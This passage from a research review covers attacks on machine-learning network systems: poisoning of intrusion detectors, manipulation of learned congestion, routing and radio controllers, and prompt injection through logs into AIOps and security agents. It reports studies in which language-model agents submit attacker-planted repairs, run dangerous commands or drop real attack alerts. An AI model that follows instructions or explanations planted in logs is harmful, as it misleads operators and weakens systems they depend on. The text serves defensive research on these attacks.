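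In 2008, Cretu and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into slices, training a small model on each, and discarding examples that some of these models flag as anomalous. A short attack contaminates only a few slices, so models trained on the clean slices can flag the attacker's examples. A later version uses old models to clean new data, but Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows these models can craft examples that all of them accept and so poison the next model.

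Cleaning may therefore fail, so operators need a way to undo the damage. They need provenance records that show where each training example came from, when it arrived and which tool labelled it. If an investigation later finds that an intruder controlled a machine in March, the operator can remove that machine's traffic from the training data and retrain. Without such records, the operator may have to discard months of data or go back to a model from before the intrusion. The records also let the operator find everything that a faulty feed or labelling tool contributed, but they don't stop an attack that nobody has discovered.

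### Evidence from working systems

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an attacker poisoning a deployed network intrusion detector. Researchers have also given poisoning limited attention recently. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) covers 50 papers from 2020 to 2025 on attacks against machine-learning network detectors and defences for them. It concentrates on methods based on GANs and gradients, which researchers have used mainly for evasion.

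The closest evidence in Nelson's work comes from email. Between 2006 and 2010, his colleagues received messages that advertised nothing and were made up of long strings of rare or unrelated words, much like his own attack emails. He considers this strong evidence that some were attempts to poison a filter. He also says there were too few to affect a large commercial service, and the senders' intentions remain unknown.

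Successful poisoning, like successful evasion, may raise no alert, and training data can also be contaminated without an attacker. Nelson cites a 2007 study by Ringberg and colleagues, which found that routing outages can contaminate the PCA detector's training data and seriously reduce its performance. An operator who found a distorted model would need good records of its training data to tell whether an outage or an intruder was responsible.

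## What can an attacker do to models that set routes, capacity and radio settings?

Controllers decide how fast a computer sends data, which path its packets take and how much radio capacity each phone gets, whereas detectors classify traffic. Controllers base these decisions on network measurements, so an attacker who can influence the measurements can influence the decisions without breaking into the controller.

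### How a learned controller chooses an action

A hand-designed controller follows written rules, such as halving the sending rate after losing a packet. A learned controller uses a policy, a function that takes the observed state of the network and returns an action. Engineers usually train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward after each action. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total

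J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward measures what the operator wants, such as high throughput or few interruptions in a video.

Many policies are no longer trained once they are deployed. An attacker can still manipulate such a policy, without changing it, by feeding it misleading information about the network's state. The policy then chooses an action that suits the reported state rather than the actual one.

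A single false measurement may do little harm because true ones soon follow it, so an attacker usually has to keep falsifying measurements over many steps. Few of a model's actions are simply right or wrong, so researchers measure the damage as lost performance instead of counting errors.

Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, distinguish three levels of access. A host-level attacker controls one or more computers and can send traffic from them. A man in the middle has intercepted a link and can delay, drop or alter packets, but can't break encryption. An operator-level attacker controls the whole network, perhaps after tricking an operator into giving up a password.

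### Misleading a sender about congestion

Congestion control limits how much data a sender may have in transit at once. If senders together exceed a link's capacity, packets wait in a queue at the router, which drops packets once the queue is full. Cubic, a widely deployed hand-designed algorithm, slows down after losing packets. Vegas and BBR, also hand-designed, rely partly on the round-trip time (RTT), the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The lowest RTT a sender has measured approximates the delay without a queue, so a longer RTT suggests that packets are waiting.

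Learned alternatives are attractive because network conditions can change quickly. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, is notoriously bad at adapting to such changes, according to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018).

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, give the reward that two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, use in training:

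Reward = [(T − λL) / B] · D, where D = min(1, m · RTTmin / RTT)

T is the throughput, L the packet loss rate and B the maximum available bandwidth. λ sets the weight of packet loss, and m sets how much delay the reward allows.

Suppose a sender achieves 40 Mbps on a 50 Mbps link without losses. The minimum RTT is 20 milliseconds, the current RTT is 30, and m is 1.2. D is 1.2 × 20/30 = 0.8, and the reward is 40/50 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an attacker changes the recorded minimum to 30 milliseconds, D rises to 1, as it would with no queue. A policy trained on this reward is likely to keep sending fast while the real queue grows. If the attacker changes the minimum to 10 milliseconds, D falls to 0.4, and the policy is likely to slow down for congestion that doesn't exist.

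A man in the middle can't edit the sender's records but can delay its packets. If the attacker delays every packet by 10 milliseconds from the start, the sender measures a minimum RTT of 30 milliseconds and a current RTT of 40. This raises D only from 0.8 to 0.9, so the attack is weaker than editing the records directly. Making the minimum look shorter is even harder, because the attacker would have to forge early acknowledgements.

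Chen and colleagues tested the direct version, a feature-space attack. They trained a second learned agent to alter the minimum round-trip time that four controllers received, by up to 5% in one test and up to 50% in another. The agent was trained on four patterns of changing bandwidth and tested on 14 others. At the 5% limit, only BBR lost more than one percentage point of bandwidth utilisation, the share of available capacity that a sender uses. At 50%, Canopy lost about 3 points, Orca 8, Vegas 11 and BBR 15. They don't present this as a realistic attack, because the attacker would need to compromise the sender's measurement software.

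Outsiders can't see the state a congestion controller receives, so the attack by Yang, Cao and colleagues in *Good Learning, Bad Performance* first estimates this state and then calculates changes that will mislead the controller. They report that the attack cut average throughput by about half, increased latency more than 36-fold and raised the packet loss rate by 45%. These effects are much larger than those in Chen and colleagues' test, but that test aimed only to reduce utilisation, so the results don't show which controllers are weaker.

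An attacker can also exploit a controller that learns by trial and error while in use. PCC, a research protocol that Meier and colleagues analyse, repeatedly tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower sending rate and moves toward whichever works better. A man-in-the-middle attacker can drop just enough packets during these trials to make both rates look equally good. PCC then tries larger differences, up to 5% either way, but never settles on a rate. If an attacker did this to 1,000 flows of 10 Mbps each and their rates rose and fell together, traffic at the destination would rise and fall by 500 Mbps. Meier and colleagues derive the attack from PCC's design and report no measured loss.

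### Do hand-designed controllers cope better?

Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which the hostile agent changed the link instead of the sender's records. At each step it set the available bandwidth to between 1 and 96 Mbps, with the average change limited to 48 Mbps per step. The agent's reward rose when the sender used less of the capacity. The reward fell when queues became shorter than under random changes, because a sender can always shorten queues by sending less.

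The researchers developed a hostile pattern against each of six controllers and replayed all six patterns on every controller. The table shows each controller's lowest utilisation and longest average queueing delay across the six patterns. The two figures for a controller may come from different patterns.

| Controller | Design | Utilisation, random changes | Lowest utilisation | Queueing delay, random changes | Longest queueing delay |
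|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.7 ms | 72.4 ms |
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 17.1 ms | 79.5 ms |
| Cubic | By hand | 94.5% | 75.7% | 12.3 ms | 51.3 ms |
| Vegas | By hand | 65.2% | 48.4% | 2.2 ms | 26.3 ms |
| Illinois | By hand | 98.7% | 80.3% | 15.4 ms | 55.2 ms |
| LP | By hand | 85.6% | 56.0% | 6.8 ms | 41.0 ms |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust, and the utilisation figures support this. Orca and Canopy changed their congestion windows much more sharply than the others, which let them follow the changing bandwidth more closely. LP did worst partly because it was designed to carry low-priority traffic and give way at the first sign of a queue.

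Queueing delay rose more for the two learned controllers, by about 60 milliseconds, compared with 24 to 40 for the others. An attacker who wanted to disrupt video calls might therefore do more damage to the learned ones. Chen and colleagues' first version of the agent that falsified the minimum RTT could attack either utilisation or delay, and it harmed Orca and Canopy mainly through delay. They chose utilisation as the target because most TCP traffic consists of bulk transfers that tolerate delay.

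In four of the six cases, the pattern that reduced a controller's utilisation most came from an attack on a different controller. An attacker may therefore not need to know which controller a sender uses. However, changing the available bandwidth this much takes a lot of traffic. An attacker who shares a 96 Mbps link would have to send 95 Mbps to leave 1 Mbps free, which is close to an ordinary flood. Chen and colleagues treat the patterns as difficult conditions that could arise naturally, and don't assume a deliberate attacker. Their tests sent real packets over an emulated link, with no other users.

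Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, had earlier used reinforcement learning to find conditions in which a protocol performs badly even though good performance is possible. They applied the method to congestion control and video streaming. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, extended this work to the actual code in the Linux operating system. Their program varies a link's bandwidth and delay to maximise the score

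(reference − target) / max(reference, target)

Here "target" is the performance of the algorithm under attack, and "reference" is the performance of another algorithm under the same conditions. If the reference reaches 50 Mbps and the target reaches 10 Mbps, the score is 0.8. Using two performance goals, Ahmed and colleagues compared each of Linux's 17 TCP algorithms with every other one and found damaging conditions in 448 of 544 cases. Every algorithm did substantially worse than some alternative under at least one set of conditions.

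In one case, the program kept the round-trip time high for about a second and then cut it abruptly, so that later packets overtook earlier ones. BBR resent a delayed packet that hadn't been lost, and the duplicate triggered a Linux bug that stalled the transfer until a timer expired. The bug didn't reappear in a newer version of Linux, but the program found other conditions in which BBR performed far worse than Cubic. An attacker who controls a link's delay might be able to reproduce such conditions without dropping any packets.

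Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, ran a similar search on learned controllers. They measure the regret under a set of network conditions e:

Regret(e) = J(best alternative; e) − J(learned policy; e)

Hè and colleagues tested learned controllers for congestion control (Sage), video quality (Pensieve) and distributing jobs among servers (Park). They found conditions in which these controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than the best of several hand-designed controllers under the same conditions. This comparison excludes conditions such as a complete outage, in which every controller would fail. On a fast link with occasional packet losses, Sage slowed down so sharply that its throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. A man in the middle could try to create such losses by dropping a few packets, which takes far less effort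 than filling a link.

These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' because the two studies make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare each controller with its own performance under random changes. Hè and colleagues compare a learned controller with whichever rival performs best, and search for the conditions that make the gap largest. Any single algorithm would probably look weak in that comparison, as the Linux results suggest. A fair ranking would apply the same search, measure and limits to both kinds of controller.

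Differences in software make that difficult. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) reports that some learned congestion controllers exist only as simulation models, while others train in simulation and later run as ordinary programs. It also says that their decisions are hard to explain, so a researcher may find a failure without learning which measurement caused it.

### One decision for a group of viewers

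A congestion controller usually affects only its own connection, but some systems pool measurements from many users and make one choice for all of them. Pytheas, another system that Meier and colleagues analyse, does this for video streaming. It groups viewers by features such as location and internet provider, then uses their reports of video quality to decide how to serve the whole group. It mostly repeats choices that have worked well and occasionally tries others.

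Suppose a group of 1,000 viewers can get video from two sites. Honest viewers measure 5 Mbps from site A and 4.6 Mbps from site B, so a system that compares averages would choose A. If 100 of the viewers belong to a botnet and report 0 for A but 4.6 for B, the average for A falls to 4.5 and the system moves everyone to B. The botnet needs only an ordinary viewer's access to the system, and it doesn't have to slow anyone's connection.

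A man in the middle could get the same result without false reports by slowing some viewers' traffic to site A. Checking who sent the reports wouldn't help, because the reports would be true. Meier and colleagues add that an attacker could overload a site by pushing entire groups to it this way. They argue this from how Pytheas works and didn't measure it.

### Rerouting traffic with fake failures

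Internet routers traditionally choose paths using messages from other routers, so an attacker needs access to a router to mislead them. This protects the network, but routers can be slow to respond to a failure, and traffic may be lost for hundreds of seconds. Researchers have therefore proposed routers that react to the traffic itself, which anyone can send.

Meier and colleagues' main example is Blink, which runs in programmable network equipment. When a path fails, senders stop receiving acknowledgements and retransmit their packets. For each destination network, Blink monitors a small sample of flows, for example 64, and moves the traffic to another path when half of them retransmit. Blink is a rule-based system because this threshold is fixed, although it takes its input from live traffic.

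To trigger the rule, an attacker needs 32 malicious flows in the sample. Blink replaces a flow that ends or stays inactive for two seconds, and honest flows in one real traffic recording lasted 8.37 seconds in the sample on average. The attacker's flows stay active, so once they enter, they remain until Blink resets the sample every 8.5 minutes. If malicious flows make up a share q of the traffic, the chance that a particular place in the sample holds one after t seconds is

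p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t / 8.37)

With q at 5.25%, the formula gives about 21 malicious flows after one minute, half of the sample after about 108 seconds, and 46 flows after 200 seconds. Meier and colleagues report that reaching half takes longer, 172 seconds on average and about 200 seconds in their experiments, but even 200 seconds leaves more than five minutes before the reset. Once the attacker has a majority, fake retransmissions make Blink reroute the traffic, possibly onto a path that the attacker controls.

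The experiments ran Blink's code on an emulated network with 2,000 honest flows and 105 malicious ones, or about 5% of the total. On a popular route, 5% of the traffic is a lot, although Meier and colleagues consider it within reach of a small botnet. The attack is easier to set up because the attacker doesn't have to establish real connections with the destination.

A learned policy in place of Blink's threshold would still have this weakness if retransmissions were its only input, because fake retransmissions would look like those from a real failure. A policy that also used their timing might make the attack harder, but the attacker could try to imitate the timing too.

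Google's Espresso and a comparable system at Facebook already choose paths by measured performance. Meier and colleagues suggest that an attacker could slow the flows on one path to divert traffic to another. They base this on how such systems work and did not test it on either company's network.

An attacker could also mislead a model that plans capacity. Suppose a path normally carries 10 Gbps in the evening, and a botnet adds 2 Gbps every evening for several weeks. A forecasting model trained on this traffic would reserve room for 12 Gbps, perhaps by taking 2 Gbps from another path. If the botnet then stopped, the extra 2 Gbps would sit idle while users of the other path had too little capacity. This is a poisoning attack, and it requires the botnet to sustain heavy traffic for weeks.

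### Radio networks with a shared database

Phones connect to an operator's network through base stations, which together form the radio access network. One supplier has traditionally provided most of a base station's hardware and software. Open radio access networks (O-RAN) divide this equipment into parts with published interfaces and add controllers that can run applications from other companies. Applications called xApps make decisions within about a second, while rApps handle slower tasks. These applications can share a store of measurements, so one can mislead another by changing the data there.

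*Unmasking Vulnerabilities Adversarial Attacks against DRL based Resource Allocation in O RAN* covers models that divide radio capacity using deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the policy is a neural network. It describes attackers who feed these models synthetic data by manipulating the signals that phones send to the base station and the observations that the management software stores. This could degrade performance or even cause lost connections. According to the paper, the O-RAN specifications also describe attacks on the models in xApps and rApps as a threat.

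A controller might divide 100 units of radio capacity between two groups of users according to how much data each has waiting. Group A has 30 megabits waiting and group B has 20, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40. A hostile application then changes A's entry in the database to 5, and the controller gives A only 20 units and B 80. Group A's real queue grows, but the controller doesn't receive the true figure as long as the application keeps overwriting the entry.

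A hostile phone mainly affects the measurements about itself. It might claim to have more data waiting than it does and so get a larger share of capacity, leaving less for its neighbours. An application with write access to the database has much more influence, because it can change the entries for every phone that the controller serves. To get that access, an attacker has to supply an application that the operator installs, take over an existing one or break into the platform.

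The false entry in this example would mislead the controller whether it followed a hand-written formula or a learned policy. A learned policy may also be vulnerable to smaller changes. If it uses dozens of measurements, an attacker who knows its gradients could alter many of them slightly, as in the evasion attacks on detectors, and keep each within its normal range. The damage in a working network would also depend on how quickly true measurements replace false ones, and on whether the operator lets applications write data that they only need to read. Even harmless applications can disrupt one another if they adjust the same settings for different purposes.

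### Defence agents that act on false telemetry

Some researchers want learned controllers to respond to intrusions as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) concerns networks in which central software sets the forwarding rules for all switches. A defence agent could use this central control to cut off an infected machine within seconds. Its state would be telemetry about machines and connections, and its reward would balance stopping the intruder against keeping services running.

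Suppose the penalty is 10 points for isolating a server, because work is lost, and 50 points for leaving an intruder on it. Isolation is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 10/50, or 20%. A well-trained policy would act roughly as if it applied this threshold, although nobody specified it.

An intruder who can falsify telemetry can exploit the threshold in two ways. On a machine they already control, they can hide signs of their activity so that the apparent probability of an intrusion is 10% instead of 60%, and the agent leaves the machine connected. They can also fake signs of an intrusion on a healthy payroll server, raising the apparent probability from 5% to 50%. The agent then isolates the server, shutting down a service that the intruder may have been unable to reach directly.

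Both attacks require a foothold, such as control of a monitored machine or of the software that collects its telemetry. They therefore mainly help an intruder who is already in the network to stay there or do more damage. How much the intruder gains depends on how far one machine's telemetry can affect decisions about others. An agent that based decisions about each machine only on that machine's own reports would expose the payroll server less, but it would also miss useful evidence from neighbouring machines.

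False telemetry does more lasting damage if the agent keeps learning while in use, because its reward comes from the same measurements. Suppose the agent isolates an infected machine, and the intruder uses another machine to produce false reports that the attack is continuing. The agent then receives a low reward for a correct decision. After enough such episodes, it may stop isolating machines, and this behavior would persist even after the operator removed the false reports.

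The same false alerts would also trigger a hand-written script that isolates any machine after five alerts, and an attacker who knew the limit could stop at four. An engineer can easily change the script's limit, but may have to test many combinations of measurements to find out which ones make a learned policy isolate a machine. An attacker can't give written instructions to an agent that accepts only numbers, but can put them in logs that a language-model agent reads.

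## What risks arise when language-model agents read logs and repair systems?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. In AIOps, the tools fetch telemetry and may also run commands on the systems that need repair. Outsiders write part of that telemetry, which gives them a way to influence the repair.

### How an outsider's text reaches the agent

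An AIOps agent usually starts work when an alert arrives, for example because a website has returned more than 100 errors within a minute. It queries logs, metrics and traces, using each result to help choose the next query. Once it has found a likely cause, it submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair. An engineer may then carry out the repair, or software may do so without human approval.

An outsider's text can reach the agent when it queries logs. Suppose someone asks a social network to follow a user who doesn't exist. The application rejects the request and logs the time, the type of error and the name the sender typed, because engineers may need them to diagnose the problem. But the "name" can be a whole paragraph. When the agent fetches the log, that paragraph becomes part of the language model's input, along with the operator's instructions. The sender needs no special access, and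 failed logins and requests for missing pages can put text into logs in a similar way.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) call this telemetry injection in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. In older log attacks, intruders insert special characters to forge entries or cut them short. Format checks don't catch telemetry injection because the entry accurately records a failed request and leaves the log's format intact.

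*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes an agent for investigating intrusions, gives a similar example from cloud storage. Whoever stores or requests a file chooses the name that appears in the log. Cloud providers should record these names faithfully, so they can't solve the problem by omitting the names.

### False explanations and direct orders

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study leaves the agent's task unchanged but plants text that gives a plausible but false cause for the errors, along with a matching repair that makes the system less secure. This differs from the best-known form of prompt injection, which tells a model to ignore its instructions and do something else.

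In their main example, the attacker requests many pages that don't exist, and the resulting errors set off an alert. In the text of some requests, the attacker blames the errors on an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls. The agent investigates, finds this text in the server's log and recommends the upgrade. It also looks up the server's exact version and adds it to the diagnosis, which makes the false explanation more convincing.

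The attacker does not know at first which model the agent uses or which inputs the application logs. An automated tool explores the public pages and submits the planted text in many input fields. The attack can succeed even if most attempts fail, because the agent may need to read only one of the resulting log entries. For every 100 requests, the tool produced about 75 log entries with planted text on a social network, 22 on a hotel-booking site and between 5 and 6 on an online shop.

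Pasquini and colleagues attacked these three demonstration applications, using two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They tried to make the agent add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and goal five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The success rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because the attacker could place text only in web addresses, where spaces and punctuation are converted into codes that distort the text.

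None of ten direct orders to ignore previous instructions worked, even on the combination that was easiest to attack and with the model's external safeguards switched off. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of runs and ignored it in 43%. A model that refuses orders in a log may still accept a false explanation there.

A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had little evidence for any explanation other than the planted one. An attacker could choose a time when nothing is wrong, but an agent already investigating a real outage might find better evidence. However, the attack doesn't depend on an alert. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule, even though these trials used the more resistant model and agent design.

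### Do newer models resist?

The experiment used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both now dated. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against the newer model, at 84% compared with 96%.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026. He placed 32 malicious texts and 10 harmless ones in realistic cloud records, such as error logs and build reports. Each model had tools to read the records and run commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they took effect. Shah ran every text five times. The table shows how often each model ran the planted command exactly, how often it ran any dangerous command, and how often it did so when the records were harmless.

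| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Same, with harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

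Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19% of trials with the planted text and in none with harmless records, so the text probably still affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about equally often in both cases, which would give an operator reason to restrict it even without an attacker.

GPT-4o followed the planted text in all five trials when it cited an invented company procedure, but in none of the five when it contained an obvious override. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest.

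Instructing the models to investigate without making repairs reduced the rate to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the others. But Shah counted only commands, so a model that obeyed this instruction could still have passed the false repair on to an engineer.

These rates may be higher than an outside attacker would achieve. Shah wrote complete records, including official-looking incident reports, whereas an outsider usually controls only a field or two. The tools also accepted any command, which a working system might not allow. No comparable public test of newer models appears to exist.

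### Misleading security assistants

Security teams also use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and suggest responses. Even a model that can't run commands may lead an analyst to overlook an intrusion, because the intruder can put text that misleads the model in the same request as the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted four kinds of text in synthetic log entries and tested them on GPT-4o-mini, a small, dated model. A direct override was an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions, and an obfuscated override disguised such an instruction as encoded data. A persona attack was written as if it came from a security administrator. Context manipulation imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict that the entry was harmless.

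They combined these with three tasks and four levels of protection, which gave 48 conditions with 120 malicious entries each. The table shows the attack's success rate without protection and with the defence that worked best on average. That defence labels the log fields as untrusted and limits the model's answer to fixed wording.

| Planted text | Classifying entries | Summarising | Recommending a response |
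|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 9% / 1% |
| Persona | 68% / 33% | 49% / 24% | 34% / 20% |
| Context manipulation | 17% / 16% | 96% / 38% | 39% / 10% |
| Obfuscated order | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Summarising was the weakest task, probably because it requires selecting what to mention. Context manipulation usually led to summaries that left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely called the attack harmless outright, so a safeguard that looks only for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

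The best defence reduced the attacks' average success rate across all conditions from 26.6% to 11.8%. However, half the kinds of text barely worked even without protection, and a sensible attacker wouldn't use them. For the persona and context attacks alone, the average fell from about 50% to 24%. Adding more protection didn't always help. Labelling the fields as untrusted reduced the persona attack's success rate on classification to 15%, but the rate was 33% with the defence that also limited the answer.

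Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would fool an unprotected classifier 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model. Tests on old models can therefore overstate a threat as well as understate it, and a defender who tests only direct overrides would be falsely reassured.

### Attacks on commercial products

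Researchers have found the same weakness in commercial tools. The security company Tenable reported in *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) that an attacker could put text in the browser description sent with a web request, and that Google's assistant would process the text when a customer asked about the logs. The assistant could then show the customer a link to a fraudulent page. The default view hid the planted text, so the customer had to open the full log entry to see where the link came from.

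Google had fixed the problem by March 2025. Its assistant no longer displays clickable links in log summaries, which makes phishing harder but wouldn't by itself prevent a false summary.

In August 2026 the startup Tenet demonstrated a group of attacks called GhostJacking on workflows that use Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog, three widely used monitoring and security services. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, even a blocked request can leave text in the logs for an agent to read later.

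In an attack reported by SC Media, Sentry's agent read a planted error and presented the attacker's "resolution" as its own finding. A coding agent then relied on that finding and ran the attacker's software, with no easy way to tell that an outsider had written the advice.

Tenet also had one AI agent develop an attack on another. SecurityWeek quoted the company as saying that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. An outsider normally can't see how another organisation's agent responds, but could practise on a copy of the same product.

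All the reported GhostJacking attacks were laboratory tests. Shah cites a real incident in which an attacker tampered with an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, and added instructions for the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Cleaning customers' logs wouldn't have helped, because the attacker corrupted the supplier's software.

### Keeping planted text away from the model

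The most direct defence is to remove outsiders' text before the agent reads the log. Pasquini and colleagues propose a tool called AIOpsShield that does this. During setup, the defender runs the attack tool on their own application, with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. The marker's appearance in the telemetry shows where an outsider can insert text. A language model then helps create templates that separate the outsider's text from the rest of each entry.

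Once the agent is in use, AIOpsShield replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether a hundred errors came from one user or a hundred. Engineers can read the original entries.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also gave the agent 12 tasks involving faults, three times each, to check whether it could still do its job. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

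That result is encouraging, but the test could have missed some loss of ability. The agent failed five of the tasks every time even with the full logs, so those tasks could not show a decline. The faults were wrong port settings and a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading what outsiders typed. If an unusual product name crashed a service, the neutral label would hide the cause.

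AIOpsShield also fails if the setup misses a field or if an entry has no regular structure for a template to match. If an application update adds new fields, the defender has to repeat the setup. AIOpsShield can't stop an attacker who reaches the agent another way, for example by getting a malicious tool installed.

Another option is to screen the logs with a prompt-injection detector, but detectors missed most of the malicious text in two sets of published tests. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, two detectors missed every false explanation and a third caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's detector caught one of the 32 malicious texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

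In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) placed a screening program, or proxy, between a security agent and its language model. The proxy used extra calls to the model to check the logs for planted instructions and the answers for leaked data. It caught 94.5% of 200 malicious inputs, compared with 25.0% for the same model on its own. The proxy wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

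The choice of malicious inputs probably explains much of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues took theirs from collections of prompts designed to make a model produce forbidden content, and wrapped them in log formats. Such requests look more out of place in a log than a false diagnosis, which looks like something an engineer might write, so an operator can't infer from the 94.5% how many false diagnoses the proxy would catch.

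Screening also raised the median delay from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, which is acceptable for a repair that takes minutes but too long for checking logins. Using a smaller model to decide which inputs needed the full check cut the delay to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the malicious inputs.

### Limiting what the agent can do

If some planted text will always get through, the operator can limit what the agent can do in response. The agent in Koutidis and colleagues' system chooses from a closed list of actions: blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user account, or running a script from a prepared template. The agent can't write commands itself; separate software checks the format of the target and builds the command.

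This list of standard actions excludes all three harmful repairs that Pasquini and colleagues tested, but it also excludes legitimate upgrades and configuration changes. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the legitimate ones need a longer list or a human decision.

The agent still chooses the action and the target. An attacker could plant text that presents a payment provider's address as the source of an attack, and the agent might block that address. The format check would not catch this, because the address is valid. As in the allergy attack, the defence would block legitimate traffic. An operator could reduce this risk by listing addresses that the software must never block and making every block expire after a short time.

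In a live test, the agent proposed 41 actions in response to 54 staged alerts. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once, it chose to stop a process but named the wrong target, in a format that the checking software would reject. In the other four cases, it proposed blocking an address when the expected response was to disable a compromised account. The system held all 41 actions for manual approval and carried out none, so the test couldn't measure how the repairs would affect a working network.

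Checks can also be stricter for actions that could do more damage. Shah suggests approving read-only queries automatically, requiring a person's approval for changes, and blocking free-form commands and any change to access rights. Bilal and colleagues attach an "operational assurance contract" to each level of their autonomy ladder. The contract specifies the permitted tools, the independent checks, the evidence the agent must collect, the limits on its budget, and how to reverse changes and record them for later review.

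An agent that only reads logs would need few of these safeguards, but if an agent could change router settings, an independent check would first have to confirm that each change leaves no part of the network unreachable. The agent would then apply the change to a small area before extending it. Because the check doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, it could stop a change that cuts off part of the network even if everyone believed the false diagnosis behind it. It would not catch a change that keeps every connection working but weakens security, unless the operator had written a rule against that.

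### Does the evidence keep up with agents' authority?

Bilal and colleagues found less evidence for agents that are closer to having write access, but they found only 13 evaluated systems in which a language-model agent performed a network or IT operations task. Eight of these only read and analysed data, and five could also propose changes or carry them out within limits. Six of the eight read-only systems had evidence from production, compared with one of the other five.

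None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence in which an agent proposes a change, an independent check approves it, and the system applies it and reverses it if it fails. None had an independent assessment of the reversal either. Thirteen systems are too few for percentages to mean much, and companies may have tested others without publishing the results. But an operator who wants to give an agent write access today has little public evidence to rely on.

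Benchmarks fill only part of this gap. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), most tests of repair agents on live systems use demonstration applications and give the agent general or privileged commands. A high score may therefore come from an agent with far more freedom than a careful operator would allow. *Incident-Arena* also treats safety as part of a successful repair, because an agent can fix one fault while causing another problem.

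*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more restrictive design for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a recorded failure after a limited number of retries.

### What human approval catches

Requiring a person to approve each repair works best against actions that are obviously wrong for the problem. An engineer will probably reject a proposal to fix a missing web page by deleting a database. Approval also gives the operator time to notice that an agent is proposing many unusual changes at once.

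Human review works less well against a repair that looks routine. The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study deliberately chooses such repairs, and the agent may support them with genuine details from the system. An engineer who reads only the agent's diagnosis sees a real version number and a familiar remedy, and may not learn that the explanation came from a failed request. The Gemini case had the same problem, because the default view hid the planted text.

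Malicious repairs are also harder for reviewers to catch when they are rare. If only one proposed repair in 1,000 is malicious, an engineer who keeps approving sound ones may stop looking closely. During an outage, engineers are under pressure to approve repairs quickly. None of these studies measured how often human reviewers accept a malicious repair.

Approval also covers only the actions an agent proposes, so an agent may be able to close an alert without anyone's approval. In the triage test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reduced false alerts from about 33 to 3 a day. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had evidence of a real attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue.

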